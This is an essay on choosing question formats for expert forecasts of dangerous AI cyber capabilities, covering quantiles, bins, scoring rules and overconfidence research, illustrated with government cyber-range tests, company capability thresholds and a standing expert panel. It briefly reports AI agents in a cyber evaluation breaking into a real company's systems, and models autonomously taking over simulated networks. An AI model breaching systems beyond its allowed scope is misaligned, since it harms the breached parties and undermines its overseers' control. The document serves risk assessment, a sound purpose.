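# Choosing question formats for expert forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

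## What experts are asked to forecast, and who uses the answers

Expert elicitation means asking specialists what they believe about an uncertain quantity, in a form that other people can use in calculations. Engineers and governments use it when there are too few past cases to estimate a frequency, as is usually the case with advanced AI. Developers, evaluators and regulators want to know when AI models will gain dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, and how much harm would follow. The answers they get depend partly on the elicitation format, which is the form in which an expert must state a belief, such as a range of values, a probability or a word.

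Much of the demand for forecasts comes from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the wording of the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model meets this level if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also meets it if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

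The date when a model reaches the threshold matters because it determines when safeguards are required. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), the company may not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But experts can't forecast when a model will reach the threshold as currently worded, because it is unclear how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". Before experts can give a numerical forecast, someone has to specify the model, the test, the deadline, and who decides whether the model passed.

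### A threshold that models crossed in public

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models, has built tests that are closer to pass-or-fail. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model has to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

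The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 11, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

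Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that its staff had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. Nobody can score that remark, because it gives no date or probability and he made it after the result. If the institute had written down beforehand, say, a 70% chance that no model would solve Zero Energy before June 2027, the December result would have counted against that forecast by a known amount.

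### What the question has to fix

Forecasters need to know which version of a model a question covers and whether its safeguards are on. The April version of Claude Mythos Preview was one checkpoint, a saved version of a model that its developer is still changing. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control technology that the earlier checkpoint had failed to solve, in 3 of 10. A forecaster given only the name "Mythos Preview" does not know which checkpoint's results to predict. AISI also switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards before testing them on Zero Energy, so the results show what the models can do, which may be far more than a member of the public could get out of them. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI had released it, so a question about "released models"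 has to specify whether a run on a pre-release version counts.

The test needs a pass mark and a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If passing The Last Ones means at least one success in ten attempts, Mythos Preview passed in April. If it means success in most attempts, the April checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (3 of 10) both failed, and the newer checkpoint passed. One success in ten is a low bar, because a model with only a 10% chance on each independent attempt clears it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). AISI allowed 100 million tokens and found that performance was still climbing at that limit, so a higher limit might well have brought more passes from the same model.

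Success on one test does not guarantee success on another. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, and OpenAI reports that it also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of skill at building exploits from known flaws. FrontierCyber, from the security firm Irregular, tests models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, with no "Elite" challenge solved. An expert who had predicted that the model would "do very well on cyber tests" would have been right about ExploitBench and wrong about FrontierCyber.

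How a question with a deadline resolves can depend on whether the event is the test run or its publication. The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published on December 1, so a question that closed on November 20 would resolve differently in the two cases. A model can also have an ability before it demonstrates it. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on September 1, three months before the institute published anything about Zero Energy, and the range itself took five months to design, build and secure. The model may therefore have been able to solve it for some time before anyone let it try. A test result gives the latest date by which the ability existed. The first recorded pass is the sensible target for forecasts because people can check it.

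OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached one of its thresholds and what to do about it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. For Astra, the company combined benchmarks with expert-led assessments. In one assessment, the model chained unknown flaws in a hardened browser until it could run commands on the host computer. In another, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI used its own judgement to decide whether this amounted to "many" critical systems. AISI later said that its own results supported the rating.

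A question that resolves on OpenAI's announcement and a question that resolves on an AISI range are therefore about different events, and different people can hasten or delay them. The rules can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after AI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A question asked in 2026 about when a model will reach "Critical" in some other field therefore needs to specify the version of the framework.

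### Capability now, capability later, and harm

Experts may be asked whether a particular model has a dangerous capability now, when some model will have it, or how much harm would follow. People often fail to separate these questions, though the answers go to different users.

On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI had to say whether Astra already had Critical capability. Its answer, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. This answer gave no probability, so someone who thought the chance was 5% and someone who thought it was 60% could both have agreed with it. It was still enough for OpenAI to act on. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it set monitors to watch every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.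 Three and a half weeks later, with more evidence, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

A crude answer like this is enough for a developer whose policy is to act unless it can rule out the danger. Anyone making a safety case generally needs to say how sure they are. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

The question about the future serves people who need a long time to prepare. Developers want safeguards in place before they finish the model that needs them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, and an earlier warning might have shortened the delay. Evaluators also need notice, because a range that takes five months to build is less useful if models solve it the first time they are tested on it. Governments need the most notice because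 they can take years to pass a law.

The record so far suggests that this question is hard. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks, measured in hours of human expert work, that the best models can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, at 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May newer models had overtaken the earlier projections. A tenfold increase in task length takes about 27 months at the slower rate and about 16 at the faster one. An expert who gave only a single date in November could not have shown that the trend might be off by that much.

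Even a model that can take over a company network causes harm only if someone directs it at a real one (or it goes there unprompted) and both the safeguards and the defenders fail. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not the risk itself. In their account, risk must be expressed as likelihood and harm, so an analyst who starts from a capability score has to lay out the causal steps that lead from capability to harm and estimate each one. The score leaves out who the attackers are, what they target and by which route.

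Events in 2026 partly bear this out. By late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has examined the case made by sceptics of the alarm over Mythos. The sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is decent evidence that capability can increase without a matching increase in harm, but weaker evidence that the capability is harmless. The patches and the models' safeguards may each partly explain the lack of observed harm. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. A few months is also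 a short period in which to expect a catastrophe.

Regulators are the obvious users of harm forecasts. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a level of risk that society has already decided to tolerate. To make that comparison, a regulator needs a forecast like "a 1% chance per year of more than a billion dollars in damage". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on signatories to model systemic risks.

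Official statements do not always give both a date and a probability. In the headline of *Cyber chief* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, but it gave no probability. The summary of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as "highly likely" to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and "unlikely" to change what they fundamentally want, but gives no date. Neither statement is much use as an input to a calculation, though both may be perfectly good advice for a company that has neglected its security.

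### Three experts and one test

Suppose three experts forecast the number of months until a released model first passes a fixed dangerous-capability test, and each gives three numbers. The organisers chose the pass mark, budget and judge in advance.

| Expert | 5th percentile (months) | 50th percentile (months) | 95th percentile (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 18 | 48 |
| B | 12 | 36 | 120 |
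| C | 3 | 9 | 24 |

Each row comes from a *probability distribution*, which spreads 100% of probability over all the possible values. Expert A, for example, puts half on the first 18 months and half on everything later. A *quantile* is the value below which an expert puts a stated share of probability. A's 5th percentile is 6 months, so A sees a 5% chance that a model will pass sooner than that. The 50th percentile, which is 18 months for A, is the median.

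*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If B made a hundred forecasts of this kind on unrelated matters, about 90 of the true values should fall between B's 5th and 95th percentiles. A single outcome is very weak evidence of calibration. For example, if a model passes after 20 months, the result falls inside all three experts' ranges, even though B's median is four times C's.

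*Informativeness* is how narrowly a forecast concentrates its probability. C's range is 21 months wide, A's is 42 and B's is 108, so C is the most informative when width is measured in months. The ranking changes if width is measured as a ratio. C's forecast is A's with every date halved, so in both the 95th percentile is eight times the 5th, and A and C tie (for B it is ten times). Informativeness is useful only if the forecast is also calibrated, since anyone can give a narrow range and be wrong.

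A *proper scoring rule* is a score under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The standard example for a yes-or-no event is a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who believes 70% and reports it expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.30. In general, an expert who believes q expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. If the penalty were the distance between p and x, without squaring, the same expert would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the score would reward exaggeration.

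We can express A's belief in different forms. Three percentiles do not determine a whole distribution, so we assume that A's belief follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of time, slightly wider below 18 months than above it.

A's belief, expressed as quantiles, is 6, 18 and 48 months. A reader can see the middle and the range but has to guess what lies between the points. A reader who spreads the probability evenly between A's percentiles gets a 59% chance of a pass within 24 months, while the smooth curve gives 69%. Beyond 48 months, the reader knows only that 5% of the probability remains. A may think that this 5% falls in year five, or that there is a 5% chance that no model ever passes.

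Bins are preset ranges of values or dates, and the expert assigns a probability to each. With bins that end at 12, 24 and 48 months, A's answers are about 27%, 42% and 26%, with 5% left for anything later. The reader no longer has to guess the 24-month figure, because it is the sum of the first two bins. But the median is now only known to fall between 12 and 24 months, and the 27% would be the same whether A considered a pass in the next six months a remote possibility or quite plausible. A developer who needs six months to build safeguards would have wanted the probability of a pass in that time, which A could have given.

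A gives a 69% probability when asked whether a model will pass within 24 months. This answer is easy to score, and it suits someone whose decision falls at the 24-month mark, but it doesn't show how A's forecast is spread over time. An expert who saw a 69% chance of a model passing next month and a 31% chance of one never passing would give the same answer. For the same date, B gives about 27%, based on a curve of the same kind, and C gives 95%. The three experts' ranges all overlap between 12 and 24 months, but nobody could tell that from the percentages alone, which seem to contradict each other.

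Expressed in words, A's forecast is that a pass within two years is "likely". One reader may take that to mean 55% and another 85%. Official lists of likelihood words try to narrow this gap by giving each word a range of probabilities. If an editor shortens the sentence to "a pass is likely", the two-year time frame is also lost. B puts the chance of a pass within five years at roughly 76% and could honestly call that "likely" too, so A and B would appear to agree in an executive summary.

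## Quantiles and confidence intervals

A fixed-probability question gives the expert a probability and asks for the matching value or date, for example, "Before what month do you see only a 5% chance of a pass?" Experts A, B and C each answered three such questions. Any two of an expert's quantiles form a confidence interval, a range that the expert believes will contain the true value with a stated probability. A's 5th and 95th percentiles, 6 and 48 months, form a 90% interval. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) describes a version that uses quartiles. The expert names a 25th and a 75th percentile, and should think the true value is as likely to fall between them as outside them.

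### From answers to a curve

An interviewer who wants A's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles often starts with the extremes. The interviewer first asks for a date so early that A sees only a 1 in 20 chance of a pass before it, then for a date so late that A sees only a 1 in 20 chance of a pass after it. The median comes last, as the date at which A would be equally willing to bet on "before" or "after". The usual reason for this order is that people who start from a best guess may stay too close to it.

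To get five points, the interviewer splits each half again by asking, "Suppose a model does pass before month 18. Which date divides that period into two equally likely parts?" A would answer about 11.5 months, and about 27 months when asked the matching question about the later half. The interviewer then checks that the five numbers are in increasing order and that A accepts what they imply. For example, A should be equally happy to bet on a pass between months 11.5 and 27 or on a coin toss.

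The simplest way to fill the gaps between the points is to spread the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles. This puts A's chance of a pass within 24 months at 59% with three points and 67% with five, which is close to the smooth curve's 69%. The other way is to choose a family of curves and have software find the one with the smallest total squared error. Many common families have only two adjustable numbers, so even the best-fitting curve usually misses at least one of three points slightly. A good interviewer shows A the result and lets A change the answers.

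More points improve the middle of the curve but improve the tails only a little. All the beliefs below exactly fit A's answers of 6, 18 and 48 months.

| What A believes about the outer 5% at each end | Chance of a pass within 3 months | Chance of no pass within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| It follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| It is spread evenly, from 0 to 6 months and from 4 to 20 years | 2.5% | 3.1% |
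| No model can pass before month 4, and there is a 5% chance that none ever will | 0% | 5% |

An analyst who picks the bell curve for convenience in effect assigns a 1-in-250 chance to a pass within three months, a probability that A never gave.

### Scoring a set of quantiles

The usual proper scoring rule for quantiles is the pinball loss. For a quantile at probability level τ (0.05 for the 5th percentile), a stated value q and an outcome x:

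- loss = τ × (x − q) if x is at or above q
- loss = (1 − τ) × (q − x) if x is below q

Suppose a model passes after 10 months. A's 5th percentile, 6 months, was 4 months below the outcome, for a loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The median was 8 months above it, for a loss of 0.5 × 8 = 4. The 95th percentile was 38 months above it, for a loss of 0.05 × 38 = 1.9. The total loss is 6.1, and lower is better.

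Under this rule, A minimizes the expected loss by reporting an honest 5th percentile. Raising the stated value by a month increases the loss by 0.95 if the outcome falls below it and reduces the loss by 0.05 if the outcome falls above it. These effects cancel in expectation when A puts exactly 5% of probability below the stated value, since 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95 × 0.05. Otherwise, A can lower the expected loss by changing the stated value.

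The rule also penalizes wide intervals. When the outcome lands inside a 90% interval, the two ends together add 5% of the interval's width to the score (for A, 0.05 × 42 = 2.1). When it lands outside, each month of the miss adds another point. On the 10-month outcome, C scores 1.55 and B scores 20.4. If the pass had come at 40 months, the ranking would have reversed, with 32.55 for C, 13.1 for A and 7.4 for B.

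### How often the intervals miss

People's intervals are usually much too narrow. In a typical experiment, participants estimate several quantities, such as city populations, by giving a range that they are 90% sure contains each true value. Typically, 30% to 60% of the ranges contain the true value. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) calls this overprecision, meaning excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, and puts the usual hit rate for 90% intervals below 50%.

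Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for ranges around facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, and studied why the ranges missed. Part of the problem is that people set widths inconsistently. Suppose someone's errors follow a bell curve and the right 80% interval is 10 units wide, but the person gives 5 units half the time and 15 the other half. The average width is right, but the hit rate is only about 71%, because narrowing the interval lowers the hit rate more than widening it raises it. The larger part of the problem is that the intervals were too narrow for what people knew, sometimes only 40% of the necessary width. On a bell curve, a 90% interval shrunk to 40% of its proper width contains the true value about 49% of the time, which is roughly the rate experimenters find.

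Most of these people were answering general-knowledge questions, not forecasting in their own field, so their hit rates are only a rough guide to how AI specialists would do. The specialists probably err in the same direction.

Overconfidence depends heavily on the question format. In two experiments, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004, *Subjective Probability Intervals*) asked people either to produce an interval or to judge the probability that a given interval contained the quantity. People were severely overconfident in the first task and almost not at all in the second, for the same intervals. Haran, in a dissertation on overprecision, found that assigning probabilities to preset ranges also reduces overconfidence and sometimes removes it.

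### Why people give narrow ranges

One explanation for overly narrow ranges, which the psychologist Anders Winman and co-workers call the naive sampling model, is that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as if they were the whole population. Suppose an expert remembers how long four earlier tests lasted before a model passed them, and gives the shortest and longest times as the range. If the new test is like the old ones, the chance that its time falls between the extremes of n remembered cases is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 60% for four cases. The expert would need 19 cases to reach 90%, and few people can recall that many relevant cases.

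Experts drawing on the same memory do much better when someone else supplies the interval. They then only have to judge what share of the remembered cases falls inside it, and even in a small sample that share is right on average, though noisy. The model therefore predicts more overconfidence when experts produce an interval than when they judge one. In a computer simulation by Winman and co-workers, overconfidence was extreme for producing intervals and practically disappeared for judging them.

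The older anchoring account holds that people start from a best guess and move away from it too little in each direction. If that were the main cause, stating a best guess first should make intervals even narrower. Block and Harper tested this, and in their experiments and later ones, writing down a best guess first generally did no harm and sometimes helped. Soll and Klayman likewise found less overconfidence when they asked for the two ends separately and added a middle estimate. The case for asking about the extremes first is therefore weaker than its popularity suggests, though that order has no downside.

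A third explanation is that people prefer to give informative answers. In ordinary conversation, a narrow range that might be wrong is more useful than a safe forecast such as "some time between next month and 2060". If people give the same everyday range whatever confidence level they are asked for, they should look overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 20%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* mentions hearing of unpublished findings that 20% intervals are too wide, which is consistent with this explanation but thin evidence for it.

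The wish to please a listener with a precise range can't be the whole explanation, because overprecision also appears when nobody asks for an interval. The experiments in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* penalized misses on one side of the truth more than misses on the other. The less people know, the further they should shift their estimates towards the side with the smaller penalty. People shifted less than their actual knowledge warranted. They had no listener to please, so they seem to have believed that they knew more than they did. Small samples look like the best single explanation, since no other account explains the difference between producing intervals and judging them as well.

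### The four-step question

The four-step question tries to turn production into judgement. It asks the expert for:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. a best guess;
4. the expert's own confidence that the range from lowest to highest contains the truth.

The first two steps don't specify a probability. In the fourth, the expert judges an existing interval, which is the task people do well.

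Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question in 2010 on epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists, who predicted disease rates and the sizes of marine animal populations. After rescaling to a common 80% level, the experts' intervals contained the true value about 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but much less so than in most earlier work. In the two studies that included a comparison, the four-step question also did better than a three-step version that set the confidence level in advance. Each study had at most a few dozen experts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

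Rescaling is necessary because one expert may be 60% sure of a range and another 90% sure, and nobody can compare the ranges directly. The common method stretches each side in proportion. If the best guess is m, the lowest value L, the highest H, the expert's confidence c and the target level t:

- new low = m − (m − L) × t/c
- new high = m + (H − m) × t/c

An expert might give a lowest estimate of 8 months, a highest of 36 and a best guess of 18, with 60% confidence in the range. Stretching the range proportionally to 90% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.5, which gives 3 to 45 months. But if the expert's belief follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range should run from about 4 to 70 months. The choice of formula, which the expert didn't make, moves the upper end by about two years. The proportional method can also produce nonsensical ranges.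 If the expert had 40% confidence in the same range, the 90% range would start 4.5 months before the forecast was made.

The objection is that the analyst partly determines the final interval. The psychologist Jon Baron made a broader point in a reply printed in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). Baron's impression of the research was that narrow ranges are a psychological problem and that "no mathematical method of fixing it will work consistently", though changing how people think about the question might help a lot. On that view, the fourth step is the valuable one, and stretching the range is a routine calculation that the expert should get to check. An interviewer can read the new range back and ask whether 90% sounds right.

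AI risk modellers already use methods like these. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows the IDEA protocol, a structured procedure for questioning experts in groups. It records each uncertain number in its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks as a confidence interval plus a mode, the single most likely value. It then fits a curve to each set of three numbers and draws random samples from the curves to estimate the total harm.

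Any forecasting exercise that asks experts for a "best guess" needs to define the term. On A's curve, the most likely date is about month 12, while the median is month 18. If an expert gives the most likely date and the analyst takes it as the median, the forecast will be about six months too early.

### LEAP, a standing panel

The largest regular source of quantile forecasts about AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

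Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, or about $167 per survey, and superforecasters receive half that. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy and for well-argued written reasons. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it.

LEAP asks three types of question, and each has its own score:

| Type | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
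| Probability | Will AI solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by a given date? | Squared penalty (Brier score) |
| Quantile, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | What will be the best AI score on the FrontierMath benchmark by a given date? | Pinball loss |
| Point estimate | What share of the panel will call hallucination a serious limitation of AI in 2030? | Squared error |

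All three scores reward honest answers, but the questions they suit are different. An expert scored by squared error does best by giving the mean, which is about 21 months on A's lopsided curve, rather than the median, which is 18. Murphy and colleagues also warn that large prizes for the top few forecasters can lead people to exaggerate, since an extreme forecast has a better chance of finishing first.

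Respondents see past data and the rules for resolving the question, and they can drag their quantiles up and down on a chart. The institute discards answers in which the quantiles are out of order. These features are advantages over a one-off survey with vague wording, but they did not prevent every mistake. One early question asked what percentage of panelists would pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that these are different quantities. An expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" sees no chance that most of them will. The institute then revised the report, according to comments under Forecasting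 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### What quartiles leave out about early arrival

Expert A would answer the standard LEAP quantile question about the dangerous-capability test with 11.5, 18 and 27 months. Suppose expert D gives the same three numbers but knows of a model in training that might pass almost at once. D therefore puts 20% on a pass within the first six months, while A puts 5% on it. The form doesn't record this difference, because the quartiles alone are consistent with any probability from 0% to 25% for that period.

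To build its pooled distributions, the institute fits a curve to each person's quartiles, using the gamma family for quantities with no upper limit. A gamma curve through these answers gives both experts about 7% for the first six months, which is close for A and badly wrong for D. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that results outside the quartiles may be less reliable.

A forecast that gives only the 25th and 75th percentiles doesn't show how early a dangerous capability might arrive. Early arrival lies below the 25th percentile when the question asks for a date, but above the 75th when it asks how high a score will be by a fixed date.

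LEAP's record shows why these regions matter. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast. It solved only 5 of 15 problems, so luck may have played a part.

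Something similar happened in spring 2026 with the time horizon, a measure of task length like AISI's that the evaluator METR uses for software tasks. On April 20 the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. A policymaker can't tell from a median alone whether the panel thought 10 hours by December was a 20% possibility or a 1% one.

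Wider quantiles help, but they do not correct a forecast that is centred too low. In January, Cotra forecast that the record time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the previous record holder, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range Cotra had forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that such capabilities are getting harder to measure, so forecasts of them may also become harder to score.

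The spring survey asked for the year in which most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median answers for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100, so the chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly 0.8 × 25% = 20%. A government that needs the chance of AGI by 2030 can conclude only that it is at most about 20%.

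Stopping at the quartiles can be defended. If people are overconfident about wide intervals and underconfident about narrow ones, as the LessWrong commenter reports for some question formats, they may be best calibrated at roughly the 50% interval. A 5th percentile from the same people could look more precise but be less trustworthy. LEAP sometimes goes beyond the quartiles, though. When it asked when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion, it reported a 5% chance by the end of 2027 as well as the median year, 2032. It also asks directly for the probability of an event by an early date. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Adding one such question to the quartiles, about the chance of a pass within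 six months, would be enough to tell A from D.

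## Probabilities for preset ranges

Asking for the chance of a pass within six months is in effect asking about a single bin. A full set of bins covers every possible outcome, and the expert divides 100% among them.

Suppose the bins for the dangerous-capability test are months 0 to 6, months 6 to 12, the second year, the third and fourth years, and anything later (including never). A would answer about 5%, 22%, 42%, 26% and 5%. D would put 20% on months 0 to 6, compared with A's 5%. The quartiles did not show this difference, and the bins show it only because the organisers ended the first one at month 6 instead of month 12.

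Some interviewers use counters instead of numbers. The expert gets 20 counters, each worth 5%, and stacks them in one column per bin. A might stack 1, 4, 9, 5 and 1. The stacks form a rough chart of A's belief, which A can rearrange, and the total is always 100%. However, the counters only allow multiples of 5%, so an expert who sees a 1% chance of something has to choose between 0% and 5%.

### From bins to an interval

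Haran's work on bins and overconfidence began with a method called SPIES, short for Subjective Probability Interval Estimates. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, had people fill in bins covering the whole range of possible answers, and then had a program derive a 90% interval from the bins. The program works as follows:

1. Start with the bin that has the highest probability.
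2. Add neighbouring bins for as long as the total stays at or below 90%.
3. If the total is still short, take the necessary fraction of the more probable neighbour.

With A's five bins, the program starts with the second year (42%), adds years three and four (26%) and then months 6 to 12 (22%), and reaches exactly 90%. The resulting interval is 6 to 48 months, the same as the one A stated directly. If the organisers had used a single bin for the first year, the program would have produced an interval of 0 to about 43 months from the same belief.

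The idea behind SPIES is that people who name two endpoints may never think about extreme values, while people who fill in bins have to give each extreme range a number, even if it is zero. They also judge ranges that someone else has set, which, as Winman and co-workers found, people do better than producing ranges themselves. Haran and colleagues ran three experiments and counted how often each kind of 90% interval contained the true value:

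| What people estimated | Participants | Interval derived from bins | Interval stated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 88% | 74% |
| High temperature in Washington, DC, a month later | 116 | 74% | 29% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 77% | 54% |

Intervals derived from bins contained the true answer more often than directly stated intervals in every comparison, but only the Pittsburgh intervals came close to 90%. The improvement came from wider intervals rather than better knowledge of the answer. In the presidents quiz, the intervals from bins averaged 36 years wide and the directly stated ones 18, but their midpoints were about equally far from the truth.

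Average width only partly explains the hit rate, though. The Pittsburgh participants also gave separate 5th and 95th percentiles. These were about as far apart on average as the ends of the intervals from bins (33°F against 32°F), but the range between them contained the true value only 74% of the time. Its width varied much more from person to person, and uneven widths lower the hit rate, as Soll and Klayman's work would predict.

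### Do bins make people less sure?

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the wider intervals were partly an artefact. Someone who faces a row of sliders may feel obliged to put a little probability on most of them, including outcomes they consider impossible. The program would then produce a wide interval even if the person had no more doubt than before.

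The experiments tested this by measuring confidence in the same way for everyone. Participants first made a prediction, such as how many points a team would score in an upcoming American football game. Some then gave probabilities for preset ranges of scores, while others gave a 90% interval or skipped this step. Everyone then rated their confidence in the prediction and gave the probability that it was within, for example, five points of the result. In one experiment, participants could also give up a guaranteed 20 cents to win 40 cents if they were right.

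Across ten preregistered experiments, Hu and Simmons found that bins usually raised confidence and sometimes had no effect. They had expected bins to lower it. The most likely explanation they found is that spreading probability over the outcomes reinforces what people already believed. Haran and colleagues had found that people gave wider direct intervals after using bins, about 21 years instead of 16 in the presidents quiz, but Hu and Simmons failed to reproduce this result.

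These results are compatible, because assigning probabilities to bins can make people surer of their best guess while also producing a better interval. An analyst who only needs an interval that contains the truth should probably accept the improvement whatever its cause, but the cause matters a great deal for the outer bins. If an expert put 3% on "more than a million deaths" because the questionnaire had a slider for it, a safety case that uses the 3% depends on the questionnaire's layout.

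Bins also produced distributions that were too narrow in a laboratory experiment reported in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2019). The experiment compared bins with a format that yields quantiles without mentioning probability, and the distributions from that format showed no sign of being too narrow. Participants using it gave several estimates of the same quantity, with a different penalty for each. If the penalty for overestimating by one unit is 19 times the penalty for underestimating by one unit, the best estimate is the 5th percentile, for the same reason that the pinball loss rewards an honest 5th percentile.

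For some quantities, though, the penalised estimates were centred in the wrong place. Participants with no information did better with bins, perhaps because they could get an idea of a sensible answer from the boundaries. When participants had different pieces of information, they did better with the penalised estimates. AI specialists are more like the informed group, so this is some reason to prefer quantiles for them and bins for the general public, though it is only one experiment.

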